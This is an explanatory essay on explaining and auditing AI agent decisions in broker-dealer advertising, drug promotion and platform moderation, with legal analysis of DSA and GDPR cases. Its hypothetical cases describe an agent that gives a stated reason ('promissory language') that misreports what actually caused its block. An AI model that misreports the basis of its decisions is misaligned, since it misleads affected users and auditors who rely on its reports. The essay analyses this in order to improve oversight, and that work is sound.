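# Explaining, auditing and correcting AI decisions in regulated content workflows

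## Content workflows in regulated sectors and what AI agents decide in them

A content workflow is the steps an organisation takes to draft, check, approve, publish, restrict or remove content. In regulated sectors, rules govern what may appear and sometimes who has to check it. An advertisement for an investment fund must not promise a return. A drug company may promote a medicine only for uses the regulator has approved. Social media platforms write most of their own rules about posts, but in the European Union the Digital Services Act requires them to tell an author why they restricted a post. Brokerages, drug companies and platforms have long paid people to check content against such rules, and they now use AI for part of that work.

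Some of these AI systems are agents. An agent uses a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text) to carry out several steps towards a goal, with the help of tools and retrieved documents. An agent that checks an advertisement might look up the firm's policy, compare a return figure with a database and then write a verdict. The organisation that uses the agent is called the deployer. A system is opaque when the people who have to answer for a decision cannot find out why the system produced it. One source of opacity is that deployers often rent the model from another company and cannot see its internals.

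An agent may make clerical decisions, such as which rule to retrieve, or final ones, such as whether to approve or remove a piece. It may also flag a claim, rewrite a sentence, or escalate the piece to a person. The clerical decisions deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because an agent that retrieves the wrong rule has largely settled the outcome before anyone reads its verdict. Not escalating is also a decision, since it means that no person will review the piece.

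### An advertisement at a broker-dealer

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for its clients or itself. In the United States, its advertising comes under Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. The rule requires communications to be fair and balanced and bans exaggerated or promissory claims. A registered principal (a supervisor with a qualifying licence) must approve most advertising aimed at retail investors before the firm first uses it.

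In the marketing department, an agent can draft the copy and fetch the fund's performance figures. Mistakes at this stage do little harm if somebody catches them later. The draft then goes to compliance, where an agent can retrieve the relevant passages of the rule and the firm's manual, flag claims and suggest other wording. Advertising to institutions faces lighter requirements than advertising to the public, so an agent that mistakes a retail piece for an institutional one will check it against requirements that are too light.

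Next the principal approves the piece or sends it back, and both the principal and the firm answer to FINRA for that decision. In practice, an agent can still make the decision if the firm lets it return drafts to marketing without review. The principal then sees only the drafts the agent passed, so no supervisor checks the ones it wrongly blocked. After approval, the firm publishes the piece, files it with FINRA if required (most commonly for fund advertising) and keeps a copy. If the agent passes a misleading advertisement, investors who believe it can lose money, while a wrongful block costs the firm some sales and nobody outside the firm hears of it.

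Case A is an invented example from the compliance step. A broker-dealer's agent receives an advertisement for a fund that gives a return figure, carries no risk warning and contains the word "guaranteed". The agent blocks it. The marketing writer wants to know what to change, and a FINRA examiner may ask a year later why the firm blocked this advertisement and let a similar one pass.

### Promotional material at a drug company

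Drug companies call their version medical, legal and regulatory review. A brand team drafts the piece and ties each claim to a reference, usually the approved label or a published trial. The medical reviewer checks that the references support the claims. A lawyer looks for liability, and the regulatory reviewer compares the piece with the label and checks that it gives the risks enough weight relative to the benefits. The team revises the piece until all three reviewers sign off, and the company submits it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it first uses the piece.

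An AI agent could do much of this work. It could draft content, match claims to references, flag and rewrite a claim that goes beyond the label, and send a doubtful one to the medical reviewer. It is unclear how much of this the FDA would accept. *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported on a March 2026 conference at which Jason Cober, who had worked at the FDA for 17 years, said that the agency had issued no guidance on AI in advertising and promotion. Companies therefore have to infer the agency's views. They also do not know how the FDA uses Elsa, its own AI tool, when it reviews their promotional material.

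The volume of content puts pressure on companies to automate. Virginia Foley, head of Compliance Forward, told the same conference that channels and personalised advertisements were multiplying while regulatory budgets were not. She uses AI to shape copy and to work with "atomic content", small self-contained messages that a company reuses across emails, television and social media. Reuse saves review time, but a mistake in one message will appear in every channel that uses it. The company then receives the FDA's letter, and the mistake harms patients and prescribers.

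### A post on a platform

On a platform, by contrast, a user usually publishes a post before it is checked. An automated detector or another user flags the post. An agent can then retrieve the platform's policy, read the post with whatever context it receives, and leave the post up, show it to fewer people, remove it or escalate it. The platform notifies the author, who may have a right to appeal.

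When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes content, it may also add a strike to the author's account. Strikes expire after a year, but an account that collects enough of them loses features and is eventually removed, according to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. If an agent misreads one post, the mistake can therefore count towards a ban months later.

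In Case B, also invented, a platform's agent removes a pharmacist's post that names a prescription medicine. EU law bans advertising prescription medicines to the public, and platforms commonly forbid users to sell them. But a pharmacist may name a medicine to explain a side effect or a shortage, and the post's purpose may not be clear from its wording alone. A broker-dealer that wrongly blocks its own advertisement bears the consequences and holds the records that could correct the mistake, whereas a pharmacist whose post is wrongly removed bears the consequences of the platform's mistake and has no such records.

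### Meta's move to AI enforcement

Meta is the best-documented deployer. In March 2026 it announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems for content enforcement across its apps and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). The systems are built on large language models (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026), and the vendors include Accenture. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) stated that the company would move to "AI-first enforcement" only once the technology had consistently outperformed existing systems in all its tests. People would still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Neither document explains how many steps the systems take or what tools they use, so some of them may be closer to one-shot classifiers than to agents.

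The rollout moved faster than "the next few years" suggests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarised a Financial Times report that, by June 2026, language models were handling roughly half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Older classifiers were already removing posts on their own, so these figures cover only the work people used to do, not all moderation. *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, treated the harms under discussion as potential risks, not yet as documented damage.

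Meta reported in March that, in early tests, the new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much violating adult solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. None of these results covers health information or political speech, where much depends on context.

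The press more often repeats two other figures, that the AI makes 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catches 10% more real violations. Neither figure is in the March documents; Meta gave them to journalists later. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), they come from internal tests that nobody outside has checked, and there is no public account of the method, what counted as an error or which languages were covered. Even if the figures are accurate, the total number of errors may not fall. If the AI makes 13% fewer errors per decision, the total will be about the same once it makes 15% more decisions than people did. An average can also hide poor results in one language.

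Meta's general error figures also need careful reading, because they use different denominators. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at under 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, apart from a brief period in late 2025 when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. That is a share of hundreds of billions of items, most of which nobody considered removing. For an author whose post was removed, the more relevant figure is the share of removals that were correct. Meta put that share at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025, in a passage quoted by Social Media Today. By Meta's own measure, then, up to 13% of Instagram removals may have been wrong even before the March rollout.

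Complaints about banned accounts grew over the same months. Dotekomanie, a Czech technology site, described Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband and had nearly a million followers. Meta told her in March 2026 that it was deleting her accounts for breaking its fraud rules, and her appeal failed. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for more transparency and human review. In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, and that the automated systems misread context, especially in languages other than English.

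The available counts are also weak evidence. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae attributes 514 of them to Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in all of 2025, while Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) attributes all 657 to Meta. The lower figure seems more reliable because it comes with a breakdown. Both figures include only incidents that one organisation documented, and neither is proof that each removal was an error or that AI caused it. The rise may also partly reflect the group becoming better known.

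The Oversight Board has been cautiously favourable. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded within days of the March announcement in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in neglected languages. They also warned of bias, hallucination (confident output with no basis) and trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and asked Meta to run regular audits and publish its test results.

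In June the Board decided its first case about a banned account. It upheld the ban, which dated from 2025 and followed threats against a journalist, so the case provides little evidence about AI error. The more than 750 public comments that met the submission terms are more informative. Many came from people who had lost accounts, did not understand why, and believed that no human had looked even at their appeal. However, people with a grievance are the most likely to write in, and an outsider cannot tell an automated decision from a hurried human one. The Board asked platforms to disclose the role of automation in reviews and penalties. It presented this as a principle for the industry and made no formal recommendation to Meta because the case was a pilot.

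On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened a wider inquiry. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites public comments on how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, what users should learn about the decision, and how to test and audit such systems. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so it is better placed to assess it than anyone else outside the company. Until the Board reports, the public cannot reconcile Meta's figures with the complaints.

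### Why an agent is harder to explain than a filter or a formula

A keyword filter blocks any content that contains a word on its list. If such a filter had blocked the advertisement in Case A, the whole explanation would be that "guaranteed" is on the list.

A scoring formula takes slightly more work. Suppose it gives 3 points for "guaranteed", 2 for a return figure and 2 for a missing risk warning, and blocks anything that scores 5 or more. The advertisement scores 7. Without "guaranteed" it would score 4 and pass. Adding the warning or deleting the return figure would only lower the score to 5, so the formula would still block it. Anyone with the formula can work this out and will get the same answer.

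Both devices are easy to explain but do the job poorly. The filter would also block "returns are not guaranteed", which is a risk warning. A language model can usually tell that warning from a promise of returns, which is the reason to use one. But it does so through billions of numerical weights set during training, and no single weight stands for "promissory claim", so listing the weights would not explain a decision. Unlike in the formula, the parts of the input have no fixed number of points. The model processes the instructions, the retrieved policy and the advertisement together, and "guaranteed" may count heavily when there is no risk warning nearby and hardly at all when there is.

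An agent adds steps before the verdict, such as retrieving documents. If the agent in Case A retrieved last year's manual, its verdict may follow correctly from the wrong document, and examining only the last step won't reveal the mistake. The agent may also read something different from what a person sees on the page. Cober gave ChatGPT and Claude an FDA warning letter in which some text was underlined for emphasis, and neither picked up the underlining. This was an informal trial with one letter, but a risk warning in pale six-point type raises the same problem.

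An AI agent's decision on the same content can also change while the rule stays the same, because models often choose their words partly at random and vendors replace model versions. According to the Financial Times report, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, although the company says its Community Standards are not changing as part of the shift. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* relays the report's claim that the models learn partly from past human decisions on appeals, so they may have picked up reviewers' habits that are not in any written policy.

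The systems around a model can also make decisions hard to explain. Meta employees told the Guardian, according to Arab48, that the company's moderation is opaque even to people inside it. It combines language models with older filtering and classifying algorithms, and thousands of constantly changing factors affect how posts rank, so staff find it very hard to explain some decisions. The testimony is anonymous, and the remark about thousands of factors concerns ranking more than removal. Still, these employees have far more access than a broker-dealer that rents its model and sees only its inputs and outputs. FINRA lists the difficulty of tracing an agent's steps among the risks of using one.

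Unlike a filter, an agent can write a fluent reason for its decision on request. The Oversight Board counts better explanations among the likely benefits of language models, and Meta's new support assistant is supposed to help users see why the company took their content down. Meta presents the assistant as separate from its enforcement systems and does not say in its announcement what record of the original decision the assistant consults before answering.

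## Record, stated reason, cause and justification

The marketing writer in Case A wants to know why the agent blocked her advertisement. The firm could show her the log of the run, pass on the explanation the agent wrote, rerun the agent to find out what caused the block, or argue from Rule 2210 that the advertisement should have been blocked. People call all of these explanations, but any one of them can be sound while the others are missing or wrong.

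The decision record is the stored evidence of what the agent received, retrieved, did and produced, and of which versions were in force at the time. The log is part of this record. The stated reason is the basis the agent or firm gives for the decision. A cause is anything in the input, instructions or model that, if different, would have changed the decision. A justification is an argument that the decision is right under the applicable rule, regardless of what caused the decision.

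The cause of a decision can be a combination of features. Suppose an agent blocks every advertisement that contains "guaranteed" and every advertisement from the firm's Tampa office, and Tampa sends one that contains the word. Deleting the word does not change the verdict, and neither does changing the office, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone. The agent passes the advertisement only if both change. An agent may also block an advertisement on one run and pass it on the next. In that case, a cause is something that changes how often the agent blocks the advertisement, for example from 3 runs in 100 without the word to 95 with it.

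### How the four come apart in Case A

Suppose the firm's log for Case A is complete and accurate. It contains the advertisement, the name of the office that submitted it (Tampa), the manual passage the agent retrieved, and the verdict, "Block: promissory language". The model received both the word "guaranteed" and the name of the office, and the log would look the same whichever of them caused the verdict. An examiner can therefore use the log to rule out causes, such as a page the agent never received, but not to identify the cause among the things it did receive.

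The verdict is easy to justify, because the advertisement promises a return and carries no risk warning. If the agent would have blocked anything from Tampa, the argument from the rule is still sound and the verdict is still correct, but the argument played no part in producing it. Philosophers draw the same distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the government acts because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

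If Tampa's name influenced the agent's decision, the firm could show this by changing only the name. But coming from Tampa does not make an advertisement more misleading, so the name does not justify the decision under the rule. Another office's name might be relevant if that office deals only with institutions, because the name then suggests the audience, which affects which requirements apply. The firm therefore has to find the cause and then argue separately about whether it should affect the decision.

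In this case, the stated reason, "promissory language", would be a good justification for the decision but a false report of its cause. The error would be hard to catch because anyone who checked the reason against the advertisement would find the word "guaranteed" and take that as confirmation.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a human version of this problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said that the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court found this rationale contrived, although the decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained" (Gibson Dunn, 2019). According to Justia's summary of the case, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary had begun working to reinstate the question a week into his tenure, with no concern for the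 Act, and his staff had tried to get other agencies to request the data. The record exposed the mismatch because officials leave evidence of their aims. An agent's log may contain no such evidence, unless the text the model writes while working is a reliable guide, which needs to be tested by experiment.

### What audit, correction and learning need

Correcting a single decision requires the least information. To decide whether the block should stand, a reviewer needs a record of the advertisement's exact text and of the rule in force, and an argument about whether the text breaks the rule. She can do this without knowing why the agent blocked it. A writer who wants to resubmit the advertisement does need to know why, because otherwise she may change the wrong thing. If the agent reacted to the office and the firm tells her to delete "guaranteed", the agent will block the revised version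 too.

An auditor checks whether decisions follow the rule. The record and a justification are enough for judging the decisions in front of her. To conclude anything about decisions on next year's advertisements, she also needs evidence of what causes the decisions, or at least a sample that resembles those advertisements, which she may not be able to get.

Learning from a mistake means changing something so that it does not recur, and the right change depends almost entirely on the cause. Suppose the agent blocks a compliant advertisement. Several different causes could produce this wrong verdict with the same stated reason. If the agent retrieved an old manual, the firm should fix its document store. If it reacted to the office's name, the firm should stop passing the name to the agent. If the firm's own policy is stricter than the rule, the agent may have worked correctly, and the policy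 needs editing.

The stated reason is not reliable evidence for any of the three tasks until somebody has tested it. Its value is that it gives the affected person something to dispute. If the platform in Case B tells the pharmacist that it removed her post for selling a prescription medicine, rather than only that the post broke its standards, she can reply that she was describing a shortage.

### The argument for seeking causes

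The case for going beyond records and justifications runs as follows.

1. A firm must show that its decisions follow the rule.
2. A decision follows the rule only if what the rule names moved it.
3. A verdict that merely coincides with the rule will fail on new cases.

So the firm needs evidence of causes.

In a hypothetical example, a firm's principals reviewed 1,000 advertisements, rejecting the 100 that contained the word "guaranteed" and approving the other 900. All 100 came from the Tampa office, which submitted no others. The firm then tests two agents on the same advertisements. One blocks any advertisement with the word "guaranteed", and the other blocks any advertisement from Tampa. Both match the principals' decisions on all 1,000, and both may give "promissory language" as their reason. Nobody could determine from these verdicts which agent uses which rule, because the word and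 the office always occur together in this set.

The next year, every office uses the word in a tenth of its advertisements, and Tampa again submits 100 out of 1,000. The agent that responds to the word blocks the 100 advertisements that contain it. The agent that responds to the office blocks all 100 of Tampa's advertisements, although only 10 contain the word, and passes the 90 from other offices that contain it. It makes 180 mistakes and still agrees with the principals' standard 82% of the time, but it catches only 10 of the 100 advertisements it should block.

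The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry on the subject, *Reasons for Action* (2009), gives a human example. Lancelot campaigns to save the rainforest because he wants to impress Guinevere. The campaign is worthwhile, so good reasons justify it, but they do not help explain why he campaigns. Guinevere is not impressed, and if Lancelot found out, he would presumably stop, even though the rainforest would still need saving.

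The example supports the argument but also shows that the third premise is too strong. A verdict that is right by coincidence fails only when the coincidence ends. If Tampa remained the only source of promissory advertisements forever, the agent that responds to the office would never make a mistake. The argument needs only the weaker premise that such an agent may fail and that its past verdicts don't indicate when.

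The agent that responds to the word does not follow the rule either, because the word is only a common sign of the promissory claims that the rule bans. Like any keyword filter, this agent would block "returns are not guaranteed" and pass "you cannot lose". Neither phrase appeared among the 1,000. So a firm that has found the cause of a decision still has to check whether that cause is what the rule names or only a stand-in for it. A stand-in may be acceptable in practice if the firm knows when it fails and sends those cases to a person.

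### Does the regulator care?

One objection is that regulators judge the published advertisement, not the thinking behind it. Its text meets or breaks the content standards regardless of how the firm arrived at it or why the principal approved it. On this view, "follow the rule" in the first premise means only "conform to the rule", and the second premise relies on too strong a reading of the phrase.

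This seems right as an account of the content standards. The census case gives the other side little support, because the duty to give genuine reasons in that case comes from administrative law, which binds federal agencies and not brokerages. Even for agencies, the duty has limits. In a passage quoted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019), the Court treated it as typical for an agency to have unstated reasons alongside its stated ones. The problem in the census case was that the only stated reason appeared to be contrived.

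But the firm has to decide about advertisements that haven't been written yet, and for those it needs to know what its agent responds to. Regulators judge a misleading advertisement only after investors have read it, and they never see an advertisement that was wrongly blocked. The argument therefore still holds as advice on what a prudent firm should find out. It is weaker as a claim about what the content standards require the firm to prove, particularly for blocks, since no advertising rule requires a broker-dealer to publish a compliant advertisement.

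### Is testing enough?

Another objection is that, although causes matter, the firm doesn't need an explanation to find them. To find out whether an agent is responding to the office, the firm can change the office's name on old advertisements and see whether the agent's verdicts change, without asking the agent for its reasons or looking inside the model.

The objection is correct, but such a test is evidence of a cause, so it supports the argument's conclusion. The objection shows only that evidence of causes need not be an account in words or a diagram of the model's workings.

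People test only the features they think of. A tester who suspects that the office affected a decision will swap the offices, but she may not think to change the file name or the order of the paragraphs. Explanations can help even when they are unreliable, because testers can treat a stated reason as a hypothesis. A test across 1,000 advertisements may show that the office matters overall without showing that it mattered to a particular advertisement. To find that out, the firm has to rerun that advertisement on the same version of the agent, which it can do only if it kept both.

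### Do people explain themselves any better?

Human reviewers also misreport their reasons, so it may seem unfair to ask more of an agent. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a classic study in which 52 passers-by in a shop picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

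In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Memorising that pair made them more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

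Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible and reporting those, rather than by remembering how they made it. Such reports are correct when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. A compliance officer who blocks an advertisement because of the word "guaranteed" will therefore probably say so, and an outsider would have guessed the same. If the name of the office swayed her, she will probably still cite the word. On this account, stated reasons are least reliable when the real cause is not a valid reason under the rule, which is when an auditor most needs them.

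The experiments differ from compliance work. Shoppers choosing between identical stockings had no good reason to prefer one, whereas a compliance officer has a written rule to apply. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and only the process is a proper target of introspection. Even if this defence of introspection is right, it does not make the stated reason reliable evidence of the cause, which is what an auditor wants.

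Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) applied evidence of this kind to regulation in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They argued that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because the critics overestimate how transparent people are. Similarly, according to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

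Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduced Zerilli and colleagues' position to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and that if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Hill accepted the first for the sake of argument and rejected the second. He argued that what matters is how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are. Human processes evolved slowly and are similar from person to person, while those of AI systems change quickly and vary with their data and goals, so AI systems may produce new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide it.

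Hill's point about stability fits content workflows well, although he offered no measurements and human reviewers are less uniform than he suggests. A vendor can replace a firm's model overnight, while a compliance team rarely changes its habits so fast. Scale matters too, because a single agent's quirk affects every advertisement the firm produces, whereas ten reviewers have different quirks. Zerilli and colleagues answered the point about scale by arguing that higher stakes call for more transparency whoever decides. For a firm that sends everything through one agent, this leads to much the same demand for transparency.

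The comparison also leaves out two practical differences. First, giving a reason tends to commit a person. An officer who has told marketing that "guaranteed" was the problem will face complaints if she approves the word next week, so she has a motive to decide consistently with her explanation from then on. An agent's explanation has no such effect on its next run unless the firm builds one in. Second, the firm can run an agent 100 times on the same advertisement with one detail changed, and each run can start without any memory of the last, which is impossible with a compliance officer. It is reasonable to ask for better evidence of causes from an agent simply because that evidence is easier to get.

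### Debevoise's five kinds of explainability

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post by the US law firm Debevoise, distinguishes five kinds of explainability. The table applies them to Case A.

| Kind | What it covers | In Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The steps taken, and the parts played by people and AI | The path from draft to verdict, including whether anyone reviewed the block |
| Design | The model's purpose, training and main features | Which model the firm uses, and why it suits compliance work |
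| Data | The data behind the model and its operation, their source and suitability | The advertisement, the manual, and what the vendor discloses about training |
| Model | The inner mechanism that produced the output | How the model's weights turned this text into a block |
| Rationale | The factors that weighed most in the decision | Whether the word or the office tipped the verdict |

Debevoise mainly argues that missing explanations matter for some uses of AI and not for others. It made its post's cover art with ChatGPT and could disclose the prompts, the drafts and the choice of model, but did not know why the model picked a particular font. It considered this harmless because cover art only has to convey its message, and readers only have to know that AI made it. Explanations do matter when a lender refuses a mortgage, because the applicant needs the reasons to check the facts, decide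 whether to appeal and improve her next application. US law entitles her to the specific reasons, but not to an account of how every factor combined. Debevoise points out that a loan officer could not give such an account either, and concludes that for most decisions generative AI can already be as explainable as people are.

When an agent drafts an advertisement, the principal can read and judge the draft, so it matters little why the model chose one phrase over another. It matters more why the model made its decision when an agent blocks an advertisement and nobody reviews the block.

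The conclusion about parity is less secure, because Debevoise uses "rationale" in two senses. It defines the term as the factors that the model weighed most heavily, which would be causes. But when it describes how a law firm might explain a job offer, the rationale is what the interviewers say impressed them, which is a stated reason. In the same post, Debevoise warns that a language model's answer about why it produced an output is almost certainly inaccurate. Yet its example of an AI tool that scores résumés assumes that the tool could name the two factors that weighed most, which skips the difficult question of whether anyone can establish those factors.

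The classification also does not include justification. A firm could give accurate explanations of all five kinds for a block that is still wrong under Rule 2210.

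## The reasons the law owes to the person affected

The pharmacist in Case B has much stronger rights to an explanation than the marketing writer in Case A. If she lives in the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the platform to send her a statement of reasons even if she doesn't ask for one. She may also have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because a decision about her post uses data about her. Neither law would give the writer these rights even if she worked in Europe, because her employer does not host content for her and its decision was about its own advertisement rather than about her.

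### What a statement of reasons contains

Article 17 of the DSA applies to hosting services, which store content for their users. A service owes the user a statement when it removes a post, shows it to fewer people, stops payments or suspends the account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The statement must give:

- the type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers
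- the facts and circumstances the service relied on, including whether it acted on somebody's report or on its own initiative
- any use of automated means to find the content or to decide about it
- if the service considers the content illegal, the legal ground and why it applies
- if the content breaks the service's terms, the clause and why the content is incompatible with it
- the ways to challenge the decision

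The statement of reasons must be easy to understand and as specific as the circumstances reasonably allow. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the law describes it as a tool for understanding a moderation decision and potentially challenging it.

Suppose the pharmacist wrote that methylphenidate, a prescription medicine for attention deficit disorder, was back in stock after six weeks. She gave her pharmacy's address and told patients whose doctor had switched them to another tablet to ask before switching back. A statement that meets Article 17 could read:

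> On 6 October 2026 we removed your post of 5 October about methylphenidate. The removal is permanent and applies everywhere in the European Union. We have not restricted your account. In the post, you named a prescription medicine, said it was "back in stock" and gave your pharmacy's address. We took these together as an offer to sell the medicine. Clause 4.2 of our terms bans offers to sell prescription medicines, including offers by licensed pharmacies. Nobody reported the post. An automated system found it, and an AI agent decided to remove it. No person reviewed the decision. You can complain to us free of charge within six months at the link below. You can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court settlement body or to a court.

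The platform could instead have relied on the EU ban on advertising prescription medicines to the public. It would then have had to explain why the post counted as advertising, and it would no longer have been enough for the pharmacist to reply that she had offered nothing for sale.

The notice is short and does not explain how the agent works. Article 17 requires a stated reason and a brief justification, which a platform can supply without understanding its own model. The platform does not have to name the model, disclose its instructions or explain why the agent treated "back in stock" as an offer. The sentence about automation could stay almost the same if a keyword filter had removed the post.

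Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also requires the statement to give the facts "relied on in taking the decision", so it must describe what actually led to the decision. If the agent removed the post because of an old strike on the account, and would have left the same post up on a clean account, the notice would be false, however well the words "back in stock" fit clause 4.2. The pharmacist could not tell, because Article 17 does not require the platform to attach evidence.

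Platforms and users also disagree about how specific the facts must be. In a complaint against Facebook, the German civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) argued that a statement must describe the facts behind the decision in enough detail to identify the content at issue. This is a complainant's reading, but it fits the article's purpose of giving users something specific to dispute.

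### X's restriction of Danny Mekić's account

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, shared a news report on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's automated system flagged the post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X restricted his whole account. His name no longer came up as a suggestion, and his posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who did not follow him. X did not tell him, so he learned of the restriction from other users. Five days after the post, X reviewed the restriction, found it unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him.

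Mekić sued without a lawyer in the European small claims procedure. X argued that three messages it had sent him satisfied Article 17. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) held that none of them did. The first was an automatic acknowledgement that pointed him to the Help Center. The second described in general terms how X scans for abuse material, and X could not prove that he had received it. In the third, sent in January 2024, X's representative finally identified the post and told him that the restriction was over, but did not explain its extent or how he could challenge it.

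X also argued that Article 17 covers restrictions on specific content, whereas it had restricted an account. The court replied that hiding an account also hides the posts in it. Finally, X argued that individual notices would be disproportionate given the number of posts on the platform. The court found that X had not substantiated this, and pointed out that the DSA places extra duties on large platforms because of their size.

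Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believed this was the first ruling on Article 17. He agreed with the court about proportionality because the article has no general exception, only narrow ones for misleading commercial content and law enforcement. He had raised the cost of compliance in earlier work, but he considered the concern mostly theoretical while platforms so often fail to send adequate statements.

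Mekić received the $1.87 he had claimed, a share of his subscription fee. According to Leerssen, the court did not order X to send a proper statement, because Mekić had by then obtained an explanation through the proceedings. Leerssen also observed that a search ban is fairly easy to prove, since anybody can search for the name. Users have no similar way to check whether a platform is recommending a post less often. Article 17 covers that restriction too, but users who do not know about it will not complain that they received no statement.

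### When the GDPR covers a content decision

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to tell people when it makes certain automated decisions about them. It must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the expected consequences. Article 15 lets a person request the same information and a copy of her data. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, she can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

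Most of these rights therefore depend on whether the decision was solely automated and whether its effects were significant. Mekić's other case against X, which the same court decided a day before the DSA ruling, raised both questions (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024).

The court rejected X's argument that the restriction was not solely automated because people had set the parameters of the detection system. People design every automated system, so under X's argument Article 22 would cover almost nothing. The relevant question was whether a person had taken part in the decision to restrict Mekić's account. A later review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. By that standard, an agent's removals are still solely automated if the moderator who clicks through them cannot overrule them.

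In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An agent's recommendation to remove content may also count as one if reviewers nearly always follow such recommendations, although *SCHUFA* concerned loans, not content.

Whether a decision's effect is significant is harder to judge. The Rechtbank relied on guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, whose criteria are whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. It found a restriction of a few days significant because Mekić used his account to present himself professionally, so being harder to find affected his work. X might also have reported him to NCMEC, an American organisation that fights child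 abuse, and the United States might then have refused him entry.

The second reason is weaker. X denied having made any such report, and in the same ruling the court found too little evidence to assume that it had. The court counted a harm that could have followed. If other courts did the same, many brief restrictions would count as significant.

*Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) describes a narrower ruling, made a month earlier by the Ghent Court of Appeal, about a politician whose Facebook page Meta had restricted in 2021. Meta could show human involvement in only one of its sanctions. The court held that reducing the page's reach affected the politician significantly, because it limited his ability to spread political messages, but that deleting individual posts and placing warnings on the page did not. Meta could not rely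 on the exception for contracts, since the politician had no way to contest the reduced reach. He received €27,279.03 in damages, according to Leerssen.

The Ghent court nevertheless found the deletions unlawful too. Meta's privacy policy mentioned "automated processing" without adequately telling users that Meta made automated decisions, which breached Article 13. This is a little surprising, because the duty to inform applies mainly to decisions with significant effects, but the article's wording, "at least in those cases", leaves courts some room to go further.

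Under the Ghent court's approach, removing the pharmacist's post would probably not be significant enough for Article 22. Her case would be stronger if the removal added a strike that led to a ban, and stronger still if she found customers through the account. Camille Hanson, who ran a teaching business and lost her accounts, would have a good case if EU law applied. It would be much harder to argue that Article 22 covers a ban on a rarely used private account. Neither ruling binds courts in other countries.

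### The fine on Uber

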